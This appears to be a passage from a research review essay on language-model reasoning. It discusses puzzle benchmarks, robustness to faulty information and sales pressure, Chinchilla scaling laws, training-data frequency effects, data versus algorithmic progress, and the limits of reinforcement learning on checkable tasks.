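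Later work supports that narrower conclusion. Malek's group found that accuracy fell as tasks became more tedious, even in tests without the flaws Lawsen had found. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested 101 models on newly generated problems, confirmed that each problem had a solution, and left out any whose answer would exceed a model's output limit. Gemini 2.5 Pro still solved only 56% of the hardest group, which includes the Tower of Hanoi, Sudoku and logic puzzles. When the models could not use tools such as running code, overall accuracy fell by about 17% for GPT-5 and by 44% for GPT-5 nano, its smallest version. Much of this weakness therefore disappears when a model can run code.

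### New rules and new examples in 2026

Changing a rule in the Tower of Hanoi tests reasoning better than adding disks, because a memorised program no longer gives a legal solution. *SpaceAct* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, on the standard puzzle and on a version in which the smallest disk may not move directly between the two outer pegs. This restriction raises the minimum number of moves from 15 to 17. All ten models solved both versions. In a sliding-block puzzle about cars in a traffic jam, seven solved the standard game and six solved a version in which one vehicle could not reverse.

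If the models had only been repeating known solutions, more of them should have failed after the change. But the puzzle had only four disks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been nearly perfect with five a year earlier, so the result isn't evidence about the collapse on long puzzles. The altered rule is also a known variant in mathematics, and Shi and colleagues say they can't rule out memorisation.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, tested models on previously unpublished tasks. The model sees three pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to ten further grids. The rule might be to recolour everything inside a box. A program generated 1,600 tasks, and the researchers reviewed them all by hand and corrected the 6% that were inconsistent or ambiguous.

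The best model, Qwen3.5 with 27 billion weights, solved 63% of the grids. It solved at least one grid on 93% of tasks but all ten on only 23%. If its errors had been spread randomly across the grids, it would have solved all ten on about 1% of tasks. So it probably found the full rule for a fair number of tasks, and for many others a partial rule that worked on only some grids. It did best when the rule depended on position, with 83% on tasks about the centre of a shape, and worst when it had to count things (33%) or decide whether they were the same (36%).

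The models averaged 54% on the original ConceptARC tasks, which have been public since 2023, and 31% on the new ones. The drop may mean that the models rely on familiarity with the original tasks, or the new tasks may simply be harder. For example, the answer to an old counting task is usually a separate bar, while the new ones require drawing the count on top of the original picture. The study covers only models whose weights anyone can download, the largest with 120 billion weights, so it is good evidence about those models but hardly any about GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

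### False information and commercial pressure

Problems in real work often contain faults, such as a wrong figure from a colleague or a website that promotes one product over another. Two studies from 2026 compared how models perform with and without such faults.

Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning*, turned 620 science and mathematics problems into conversations of 3 to 13 steps. In the altered version, one step contained a fault, such as an unusual term, a false premise, altered data or an appeal to authority. The table shows how many percentage points the share of tasks solved fell for three of the eight models, and the average fall across all eight.

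| Where the fault lies | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 | Claude Opus 5 | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terms, units or conditions | 11.2 | 11.9 | 4.3 | 9.4 |
| Evidence | 20.1 | 24.7 | 15.4 | 21.7 |
| Reasoning | 49.7 | 53.2 | 43.3 | 50.7 |
| Conclusion | 30.5 | 28.0 | 29.4 | 31.5 |

GPT-5.6 lost more than GPT-5.5 in three of the four rows, and its higher starting scores don't fully explain this. When the fault was a false premise, GPT-5.6 fell from 96.4% on clean problems to 65.3% on faulty ones, while GPT-5.5 fell from 94.8% to 73.5%. Claude Opus 5 started lower than both, at 89.1%, and fell only to 72.2%.

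Claude Opus 5 was also the automatic judge, which might have biased the scoring in its favour. But human judges scored the answers too, and an answer counted as correct only if both agreed.

These drops in accuracy don't measure memorisation, because the large ones came from faults that actively mislead, such as a statement that treats a correlation as a cause. Harmless changes had a fairly small effect: swapping a scientific term for an equivalent one lowered accuracy by about 3 points early in the conversation and 10 points late in it. The models seldom detected the misleading faults. Given faulty evidence, they completed their steps almost as smoothly as before, so the work would look normal to a user. When an error spread beyond the step where it first appeared, it lasted to the end in 83% of cases.

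Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026), in *CAVEAT*, built nine imitation online marketplaces and asked models to buy, for example, the cheapest laptop that met certain requirements. Each task had exactly one best product. The shop had a neutral version and a version that used common sales techniques, such as sponsored listings, fees that appear late and warnings that stock is running out. The products and prices were the same in both.

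Models from five families bought the best product 78.6% of the time in the neutral shops and 17.3% of the time in the others. Sponsored placement lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's rate more than any other single technique. In a harder test with 2,112 products on 88 pages, the same model, set to reason at length, bought the best product in 90% of neutral trials and in none of 50 trials under pressure. In each of those 50 trials, it stopped on the first page and bought an acceptable product instead.

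The researchers then added software that made the model establish exactly what was requested before browsing and check its decision before paying. Its success rate on the harder test rose from 0% to 80%. So the model had been able to find the best product but had stopped looking too soon. The fault was more in its behaviour than in its ability, like the missing steps in GPT-4's answers in 2023. A company that uses such a model can take steps to reduce it.

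### Newer generations and smaller models

The shopping study gives the clearest evidence of improvement from one generation to the next. Under sales pressure and with little reasoning, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 hardly ever bought the best product, while GPT-5.5 did so in 11.7% of trials and GPT-5.6 Sol in 51.7%. With more reasoning under the same pressure, GPT-5.5 reached about 50% and Sol 90%, so the pressure can have lowered Sol's score on these tasks by at most ten points.

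Yet Lyu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 performed worse than GPT-5.5 with most kinds of faulty information. This may differ from the marketplace result because a model in the marketplace can find the correct price if it keeps searching, and newer models search more. In the science conversations, the false statement is part of the task itself, so the model has to question the material it was given. Developers train models to follow instructions and use the material they receive, so more of this training might not help and could even do harm. This explanation is a guess, and the differences between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 are mostly only a few points.

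Open models have improved quickly on new visual puzzles. In Mondorf's study, Qwen3 with 32 billion weights solved 10.5% of the grids, while the slightly smaller Qwen3.5 solved 63%. A result from one generation of small models can therefore be badly out of date by the next.

Smaller models often remain fragile after the largest ones have improved. GPT-5.6 comes in three sizes. When choosing products under sales pressure with little reasoning, the smallest, Luna, never bought the best one, and the middle one, Terra, did no better than GPT-5.5. Shi and colleagues found a similar divide in spatial tasks such as moving an object through a series of holes. They rotated the scene or covered part of it in some tasks, which made the tasks harder to see but didn't change the solution. The three strongest models solved 12 of 18 such tasks, and the other seven solved none of 42. These changes make a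 task harder as well as different, but the results show that general claims about what "language models" can do are misleading when the models differ this much.

Model size made less difference when the information was false. DeepSeek V4 Flash lost slightly less accuracy than the larger V4 Pro when the evidence or reasoning was faulty, but it lost more when the conclusion was faulty.

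## How progress depends on the amount and content of training text

A model that answers an edited puzzle as if it were the famous original was probably trained on many copies of the original. Training on more text makes a model better at predicting text of every kind, but the model also does best on the words and tasks that appear most often in that text. If most of the progress between versions comes from the amount of text, the gains should be fairly general, but if most of it comes from the content, they should depend on what developers put into the training data.

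### The scaling law

A developer with a fixed computing budget can spend it on a larger network or on more text. To find the best split, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion weights on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted one formula to the results:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The loss is the average penalty per token from pre-training, −log p. N is the number of weights in the network and D is the number of tokens of training text. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited text, because nobody can be sure which word a writer will choose next. The second term is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the third is from limited text. A and B set how large those two terms are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N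 and D grow.

The constants in the original paper were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results from the coloured dots of a published chart and fitted the formula again. Hoffmann's team had averaged the errors where it should have summed them, which made its fitting program stop too early, and the paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28. The corrected version is

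loss = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The table shows the formula's results for two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla, which took about the same amount of computation to train. The last column is for a hypothetical Chinchilla trained on enough extra text to halve the data term.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla | Chinchilla with more text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion | 70 billion |
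| Tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion | 9.3 trillion |
| E | 1.8172 | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| Size term | 0.0503 | 0.0815 | 0.0815 |
| Data term | 0.1321 | 0.0752 | 0.0376 |
| Predicted loss | 1.9996 | 1.9739 | 1.9363 |

Multiplying the text by k divides the data term by k^β, so halving the term takes 2^(1/β) times as much text, which is about 6.6 times with the corrected exponent and about 12 times with the original paper's. Either way, the gain is small. With natural logarithms, a loss of 1.9739 means the model typically gives the true next token a probability of 13.9%. Training on 6.6 times as much text would raise that to 14.4%, and no model could exceed 16.2% on this kind of text.

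Earlier advice was to spend most of any extra computing on a larger network. With ten times the computing, the network would grow 5.5 times and the training text only 1.8 times. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each, with roughly 20 tokens of text per weight. Their original constants implied about 70 tokens per weight, but the corrected ones agree with the figure of 20. Chinchilla, a quarter the size of Gopher, beat it across a wide range of tests, including by more than seven points on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects.

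The formula has held up fairly well. *Skaling* (2026) offers a modified version that usually predicts new training runs more accurately, but the original still accounts for 99.5% of the variation in one large set of runs. Developers often deliberately ignore the 20-token rule. Olmo 3 trained on about 170 tokens per weight, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers accept less efficient training to get a small model that is cheap to run.

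### From lower loss to new abilities

Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens depend more on grammar, common phrases or topic than on reasoning. A model can therefore lower its loss by learning more surnames, or get better at proofs with little change in its loss. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes an experiment in which two models predicted text equally well but performed very differently on the tasks tested. Forecasts of task scores from computing budgets are much less reliable than forecasts of loss, according to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026).

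Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. On three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion weights scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8% and one with 175 billion scored 80%. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it from the smaller ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the scoring creates the jump. If a five-digit answer counts only when every digit is right, a model that gets each digit right 50% of the time scores 3%, and one that does so 95% of the time scores 77%. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules that give no partial credit.

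Scoring doesn't explain every sudden jump in performance. Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), used scores that change gradually and still found that performance on two broad exams rose sharply once loss fell below a threshold. Chance also plays a part. Berti and colleagues report work from 2026 in which researchers trained many copies of the same small model from different random starting points. Some copies learned a task and others failed completely, and the share that learned it rose smoothly with size. A plot of one model per size can therefore show a sudden jump or a steady climb, depending on luck, and neither pattern shows whether the ability is general.

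*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) tracked models with 410 million to 13 billion weights and found that tasks became solvable in a fairly consistent order, even across model families trained on different data. If each skill depended only on how much practice a particular dataset contained, the order should have varied more. The consistency suggests that some skills build on others, which favours the view that progress is at least partly shared across skills.

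### Common words and common tasks

Multiplying by 23 is about as hard as multiplying by 24, but GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, was over 20 percentage points more accurate with 24, which is more common in its training text. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) could make this comparison in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* because GPT-J's developers had released the text. They gave the model two worked examples and asked it to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50. Its average accuracy was 36%, but it was 78 points more accurate on the most common tenth of the numbers than on the least common tenth.

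Part of that gap probably reflects difficulty, because numbers such as 2 and 10 are common in text and also easy to multiply by. The gap was 17 points on addition, where GPT-J averaged 88%. The study still shows that GPT-J did not multiply using the general procedure that children learn at school.

A fairer comparison uses two tasks that need the same steps, such as decoding two shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common online than a shift of 12. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the same sentence encoded with each shift. GPT-4 correctly decoded the shift-13 version as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning," but decoded the shift-12 version as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

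The wrong answer is fluent English, as one would expect from a system trained to produce likely text. McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy depended on how likely the correct answer was as text, even when the task stayed the same. GPT-4 decoded 51% of ciphers when the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. It reversed lists of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% when it was not. Someone following the rule letter by letter, or word by word, would do about equally well on likely and unlikely text.

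A year later the same team repeated some of the tests on a preview of o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024). On the cipher, o1 scored 92% for the most likely messages and 47% for the least likely. It was far more accurate than GPT-4 on both, but the gap between likely and unlikely messages was no narrower.

The gap between common and rare tasks nearly vanished. For example, o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words 100% of the time and from the second letters 99.9% of the time, although it used far more tokens on the rarer task. Scores this high could hide a gap, so the team made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was again better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. Training for reasoning had made o1 much more reliable on rare tasks but had not removed its advantage on familiar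 ones.

Both models are now old, and a current model that can run code could decode any shift cipher in a few lines. But in *ShadowBench* (2026), which used questions that hide the name of the person or thing they are about, the leading models still did better on well-known subjects in every category. Models that reasoned before answering, the best of which was Claude Sonnet 4.6, did better overall because they could work out the hidden name first and then recall facts about it.

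Popularity can also lead a model to the wrong answer. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found a preference for popular options in multiple-choice tests of 22 models, using Wikipedia page views to measure popularity. The correct option is often less popular than the wrong ones, so this preference can lower a model's score. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) traced models' judgments of popularity to their training text by counting mentions of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train the open OLMo models. The models' judgments matched these counts more closely than they matched Wikipedia page views.

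These are correlations, and common things may differ from rare ones in other ways. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the training text itself in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*. They trained small models, with 163 million weights, and tested them at many points during training on comparing two things, such as the areas of France and Brazil. At first the models chose the country that appeared more often in the training text, which is a reasonable guess because larger countries do get more mentions. Later they tended to choose by position, consistently favouring either the first or the last country in the question. They learned to compare the areas only after that.

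When Chan and colleagues rebalanced the training text so that all countries appeared about equally often, the first phase, in which the models relied on frequency, weakened, and the models learned the actual comparison sooner. The amount of relevant text also mattered. When example comparisons made up 0.01% of the training data, the models never learned the task and kept relying on position. At 0.1% they went through all three phases, and at 1% they went directly from relying on frequency to answering correctly.

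OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion weights, trained on ordinary text, went through the phases in the same order, although some phases were missing for some tasks and sizes. A model can therefore start with a shortcut and replace it with a proper method as it gets more relevant training, which counts against the idea that language models only learn shortcuts. But the small models never lost the shortcut entirely. Even late in training, they were more accurate when the right answer was also the more common name, and a model may never get past the shortcut on subjects that its training text covers too little.

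Training text can also raise scores on a chosen set of tests without helping on others. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, measured how closely the word frequencies of a body of text match those of a test:

mismatch = −Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w)

Here Q(w) is word w's share of the test's words, P(w) is its share of the training text, and the sum is over all the words in the test. The mismatch is measured in bits, and a drop of one bit means the test's words are typically twice as common in the training text.

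Kim and colleagues filtered a large collection of web pages, keeping only the documents that best matched seven chosen tests. They trained models of about 1.3 billion weights on equal amounts of text from the filtered and unfiltered collections. Average accuracy on the seven tests rose by about 14 points for each one-bit improvement in the match. On four other tests of common sense and reading, average accuracy fluctuated with no trend, although these tests shared much of their vocabulary with the original seven.

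A developer who reported only the first seven tests would seem to have built a better model, even though much of the gain came from choosing text that resembled those tests. The models were small and had no post-training, so the result may not apply to large reasoning models, but it is a controlled example of incremental gains.

### How much text is left

More text lowers the loss and covers more rare subjects, but the supply is limited. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimate the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. In their 2024 revision, they expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032, or sooner if developers trained small models on very large amounts of text. In 2022 the group had expected high-quality text to run out before 2026. It moved the date later partly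 because research had shown that carefully filtered web pages make good training text and that models can usefully train on the same text several times.

Three hundred trillion tokens is about 55 times the amount Olmo 3 was trained on in its main pre-training stage. Under the corrected scaling law, a developer starting from Olmo 3's amount could halve the data term slightly more than twice before using all 300 trillion tokens. This estimate is rough because the law's constants come from much smaller models and different text.

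Synthetic data, which AI models generate, has made the limit less important than it seemed in 2022. One way to use it is distillation, where a small model learns from the output of a larger one. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, Gradient Updates, an early example was DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 40% fewer weights and 3% of the training compute.

Distillation by itself mostly reduces the compute needed for existing abilities and doesn't raise the best model's level. A more promising approach is to have a model reason at length and then train it, or its successor, to reach the same answers with less reasoning. In mathematics and programming, software can discard most of the wrong answers before training, so developers can produce useful new text. None of these methods can supply a rare fact that appears in no source. Synthetic data probably relieves the shortage of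 training text most where answers are easy to check and least for obscure knowledge, so it may widen the gap between a model's strong and weak subjects.

### Better data or better algorithms

Developers now need much less computing to reach a given level of performance than they did a few years ago. A post in Epoch AI's newsletter collects estimates of how fast the requirement falls, which range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, including error margins. The author's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. One of the simpler comparisons is between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, a much later OpenAI model that took the same amount of computing to train. The later model does far better on MMLU, which suggests a twofold to fivefold fall a year.

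People usually call these gains in training efficiency "algorithmic progress", but that name may be wrong. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, training would become a million times more efficient in six years. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, and the newsletter's author doubts that the differences in their design could explain a gain that large.

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in August 2025 that most of the improvement comes from better data. The newsletter considers his argument the best case for this view. Developers used to train on web pages mostly as they found them. They now filter and process the text heavily, and much of it is synthetic and aimed at the tasks they want models to do well on. They also pay a great deal for data. Surge AI, a data supplier, had revenue of over $1 billion.

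Another possibility is that a few old inventions yield larger efficiency gains as models grow. In one set of experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM, an older design, in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. Extending those trends to runs of the size common around 2024 gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold. Most of that gain comes from two changes, the move to the transformer and the rebalancing of model size and amount of training text that followed Chinchilla. A company that only trained larger models would therefore seem to be inventing better algorithms every year. But the trends are extended five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, so the total is very uncertain.

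Steven Byrnes divides the progress differently in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He estimates that improvements to the core learning method since 2018 have raised training efficiency less than tenfold over a well-tuned transformer, or about 30% a year. He treats better data, methods for handling long documents and tuning for particular hardware as separate kinds of progress. He also separates reasoning at length, because it can't sensibly be expressed as a saving in computing.

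Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It cost $73 to train, whereas GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, roughly 600 times as much. He suggests that the saving might break down like this:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Tuning for particular hardware | 2.5 |
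| Better data | 8 |

The factors multiply to 600, but they are guesses, and Byrnes says he is not an expert on training these models. If they are right, data contributed more than any other single factor. But algorithms and tuning together saved more than data did, a combined factor of 12.5, so this example doesn't support the claim that data accounts for most of the progress.

The two sides are partly measuring different things. The transformer experiments measure efficiency by loss, while Millidge and Byrnes focus mainly on task performance. Kim and colleagues' filtering experiment suggests that training on text that resembles a test can raise the test score a lot without making the model much better at predicting text in general. Better algorithms could therefore explain most of the progress in loss, and better data much of the progress in scores.

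A better learning algorithm helps a model learn more from any text, so its benefits should reach every field the text covers. Gains from scale should also reach all of these fields, though they would slow if computing budgets stopped growing. Gains from better data are harder to predict. They may be limited to tasks similar to the chosen material, in which case each new field needs its own expensive data, or the material may teach methods that work in other fields.

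The newsletter's author thinks that both data and scale matter, and points out that models improved over the previous year without much growth in the computing used to train them, which is easier to explain by better data. The author also thinks that training aimed at benchmarks exaggerates progress only somewhat, because models generalise to some extent. If data has become the main source of recent gains, progress should be fastest in the areas where developers have invested in data, even if some of the gains spread to other areas. Researchers could test this by training an old model design on new data and a new design on old data, with the same amount of computing, and comparing the two on tasks that neither dataset was meant to improve.

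## Training aimed at particular tasks, and how far its gains spread

If much of the recent progress comes from material that developers chose for particular tasks, whether models have gained general reasoning depends largely on how far the gains spread beyond those tasks. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is the clearest example of such targeted training, because the developer decides exactly what the model is trained on.

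### How the training works

In each round, the model makes several attempts at a task, a program checks them, and training makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. In GRPO, a common version of this method, an attempt earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The size of the adjustment depends on how the attempt compares with the others at the same task. In simplified form,

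advantage = reward for this attempt − average reward for all attempts at the task

If two of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25, so each pass has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. A rare success therefore changes the model more than a common one. The method also discourages large changes to a token's probability in any single update.

The check usually covers only the final answer, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation. Training then makes every step in a successful attempt more likely, including any mistakes.

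If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem on 1% of its attempts will fail all eight about 92% of the time. So the training mostly makes the model more reliable at what it can already do occasionally, although practice on easier problems may help it start solving harder ones.

### Where the tasks come from

Developers use the term "environment" for a task packaged with its files, tools and a program that checks the result. A software environment might contain a program with a bug and tests that pass only once the bug is fixed. Companies buy environments from suppliers or build their own, partly with AI.

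In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt calculated that a company with $1 billion could buy 10 million training environments at $100 each or 100,000 at $10,000 each. He estimated that training on one hard software task might cost $10 to $1,000 in compute, because the model makes 100 to 1,000 attempts at 10 cents to $1 each. He thought it reasonable to spend a similar amount on creating the task.

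Some environments train models to do AI research. In a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Ryan Greenblatt gave the example of a model that receives eight chips and has to improve the training of a small language model, about the size of GPT-2. The result is easy to measure and partial progress is visible, whereas someone working on a proof often can't tell how close they are to finishing.

Suppose a new version of a model is trained on 100,000 software tasks and then scores higher on a software test. The score could have risen because the model became better at programming in general, or because its training covered more of the kinds of problem in the test.

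Developers can check training tasks for copies of test items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meanings. But a training task can improve test results without being a copy. *Soft contamination* examines training text that is equivalent in content to a test question but has none of its wording. Such text can also improve a model's answers to other questions of the same type, which the study calls "shallow generalization".

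### Giving older and newer models the same practice

One way to separate a general gain from extra practice is to give every model the same practice before the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, did this with 56 open models with 70 million to 70 billion weights. "Training on the test task" means using knowledge of a test to shape training, for example by adding question-and-answer exercises, without using the test questions themselves. The researchers don't consider this cheating, and compare it to runners training at altitude for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, a method the organisers never banned.

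The team divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, when developers had begun to report such practices. It then estimated the newer models' lead with this formula:

accuracy = chance level + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

C is the compute used in pre-training, c is the point at which scores start to rise above chance, and α is how fast they rise. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute.

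Next, the team trained all the models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests. For GSM8K, a set of school word problems, they instead used about 600,000 mathematics exercises. The table shows the newer models' lead in percentage points. ARC here is a set of school science questions, unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles.

| Test | Lead before the shared training | Lead after it |
|---|---|---|
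| MMLU, multiple choice | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC, multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

About 93% of the lead on MMLU and 97% of the lead on GSM8K disappeared, and none of the remaining differences was statistically significant. The team could also create such a lead. When it gave the practice to only some copies of the older models, those copies scored 8.6 points higher than the others on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K.

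On ARC and HellaSwag, newer models led older ones by 11 to 12 points, but only when the options appeared as a list and the model had to pick one. When the team instead took the answer text to which a model assigned the highest probability, newer models were hardly better. The pattern was the same on MMLU, so the newer models had mostly become better at multiple-choice questions and hadn't necessarily gained knowledge.

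GSM8K has no answer options, so this explanation doesn't apply there. Practice on mathematics exercises presumably teaches a model some mathematics, and the older models' improvement was probably real. The GSM8K result suggests that the newer models had no large advantage apart from that practice.

The study compares models at equal computing, so newer models may still be better overall, because developers have kept increasing the computing they use. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found similar results on five more benchmarks and 36 chat models, but all the models they tested were open and came out before the large reasoning models. The study is strong evidence about progress around 2023 and 2024, and a reason to repeat the comparison on current models.

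It also explains some of the sudden jumps in ability described earlier. Older models began to beat chance on MMLU at about 10²² calculations of pre-training, but at only about 6 × 10²⁰ when they were first given 64,000 practice examples. Many smaller models apparently had some of the relevant knowledge but couldn't handle the format.

### New ability, or easier access to old ability

Reinforcement learning could give a model new ways to solve problems or make it use its existing ways more often. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after the training to test which happens. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeded (pass@k).

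The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but as the number of attempts rose into the tens and hundreds, the untrained models caught up and then overtook them. This happened in mathematics, programming and visual problems. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, the share solved within 128 attempts was about 9 percentage points higher for an untrained model with 32 billion weights than for its trained counterpart.

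For example, suppose training raises a model's success rate on one problem from 10% to 90% and lowers it on another from 2% to zero. Its average success rate rises from 6% to 45%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the model would almost certainly have solved both before this training, and could solve only the first afterward.

A model given many attempts can also reach the right answer by guessing. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one about 63% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the untrained model's correct solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. They found at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25 GSM8K problems and for five of six from the examination. Guessing is even less plausible in programming, where the code has to pass every test.

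The group concluded more broadly that all the trained models' reasoning paths already existed in the untrained models. The evidence for this is weaker. One measurement, of the probability the untrained model assigned to the trained model's solutions, used only two problems and 16 solutions from each model. Letting the model make 32 attempts per task in training instead of eight helped slightly, but the untrained model still did better in the end. The group left open whether much more training would change the result.

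Yue and colleagues also found that distillation, here training a small model on a stronger model's written reasoning, did increase the range of problems the small model could solve. The stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, had itself been trained with reinforcement learning. R1 is also far larger, so the comparison doesn't show whether its better methods came from that training or from its pre-training.

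*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base* (2026) takes the opposite view in its title. A curriculum orders the training tasks, usually from easier to harder. In principle, this could help with problems the model never solves at first, because by the time it reaches them it might solve them occasionally and have some successes to learn from.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that more reinforcement learning lets models do things they couldn't do before, however much computing power they used when run. It gives the example of many of METR's tasks, which are much longer than a mathematics problem. If a model gets each step of a 100-step task right 90% of the time, it will complete the task about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per step, it will succeed in 37% of attempts. Training that only made existing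 skills more reliable could therefore make a long task feasible when it was practically impossible before.

The training also teaches models to make use of longer reasoning. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the earlier model it was probably built on. The newer model was only slightly better when both wrote the same amount. Most of its advantage came from writing about 30 times as much.

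### Why trained models lose some solutions

Yue's group found that the range of problems a model could solve shrank as training went on. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, blame the training data. Worked solutions usually show the successful path but not why the writer chose it over others. A model that imitates them may learn to commit to one path based on an irrelevant cue.

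They tested this on small models with puzzles that involved finding a route through a branching graph. In one version, the training solutions ran from start to finish, so the first step was a choice between branches with nothing to show which was right. In the other, the same solutions ran backwards from the target, which removed the choice. Models trained on the backward solutions soon solved nearly every puzzle and kept doing so. For models trained on the forward solutions, success on a single attempt kept improving, but success over many attempts rose and then fell. These models had become as confident when they took the wrong branch as when they took the right one.

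A second experiment used GSM8K problems with half the solutions in words and half in computer code. The models lost much of their range during training when each problem had only one kind of solution, but little when each problem had both, though the overall mix was the same.

Most of these experiments trained models to imitate worked solutions, but a smaller check with reinforcement learning gave the same result on the graph puzzle. Nguyen and colleagues also recovered part of the lost range without retraining, by making the models vary the first words of their answers, so at least some of the missing solutions were still in the network. For small models, the evidence mostly supports the view that this training changes which abilities a model uses. It is much less informative about large models trained on far more tasks.

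### Two forecasts, and what happened in 2026

Whether this training can keep driving progress depends partly on its cost. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative), Ord writes that OpenAI's GPT series improved up to GPT-4 largely because the company increased pre-training about a millionfold. In November 2025 he estimated what similar growth in reinforcement learning would achieve.

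Ord used two charts that OpenAI had published with o1. Scores on a mathematics competition rose from about 20% to 80% when the model used 100 times as much computing to answer. With 100 times as much reinforcement learning, they rose only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take roughly 4,300 times as much training, which Ord rounds to 10,000. The training curve for o3 agrees fairly well with this estimate, rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training.

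A likely reason is that the model learns only whether a whole attempt, which may run to thousands of tokens, was right or wrong, whereas pre-training gives it something to learn from at every token. Developers could still improve early reasoning models with little extra computing because they had started with so little of this training. If it uses 1% as much computing as pre-training, increasing it tenfold raises the total by about 9%. Once the two use equal amounts, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached that point by July 2025.

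Ord expected "another jump or two" beyond GPT-5 and then the end of cheap gains from this source. Further progress would come mainly from longer reasoning, which adds to the cost of every use. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* had already forecast a slowdown. If reasoning training kept growing tenfold every few months, it would reach the limit of available computing within perhaps a year and then grow only about fourfold a year.

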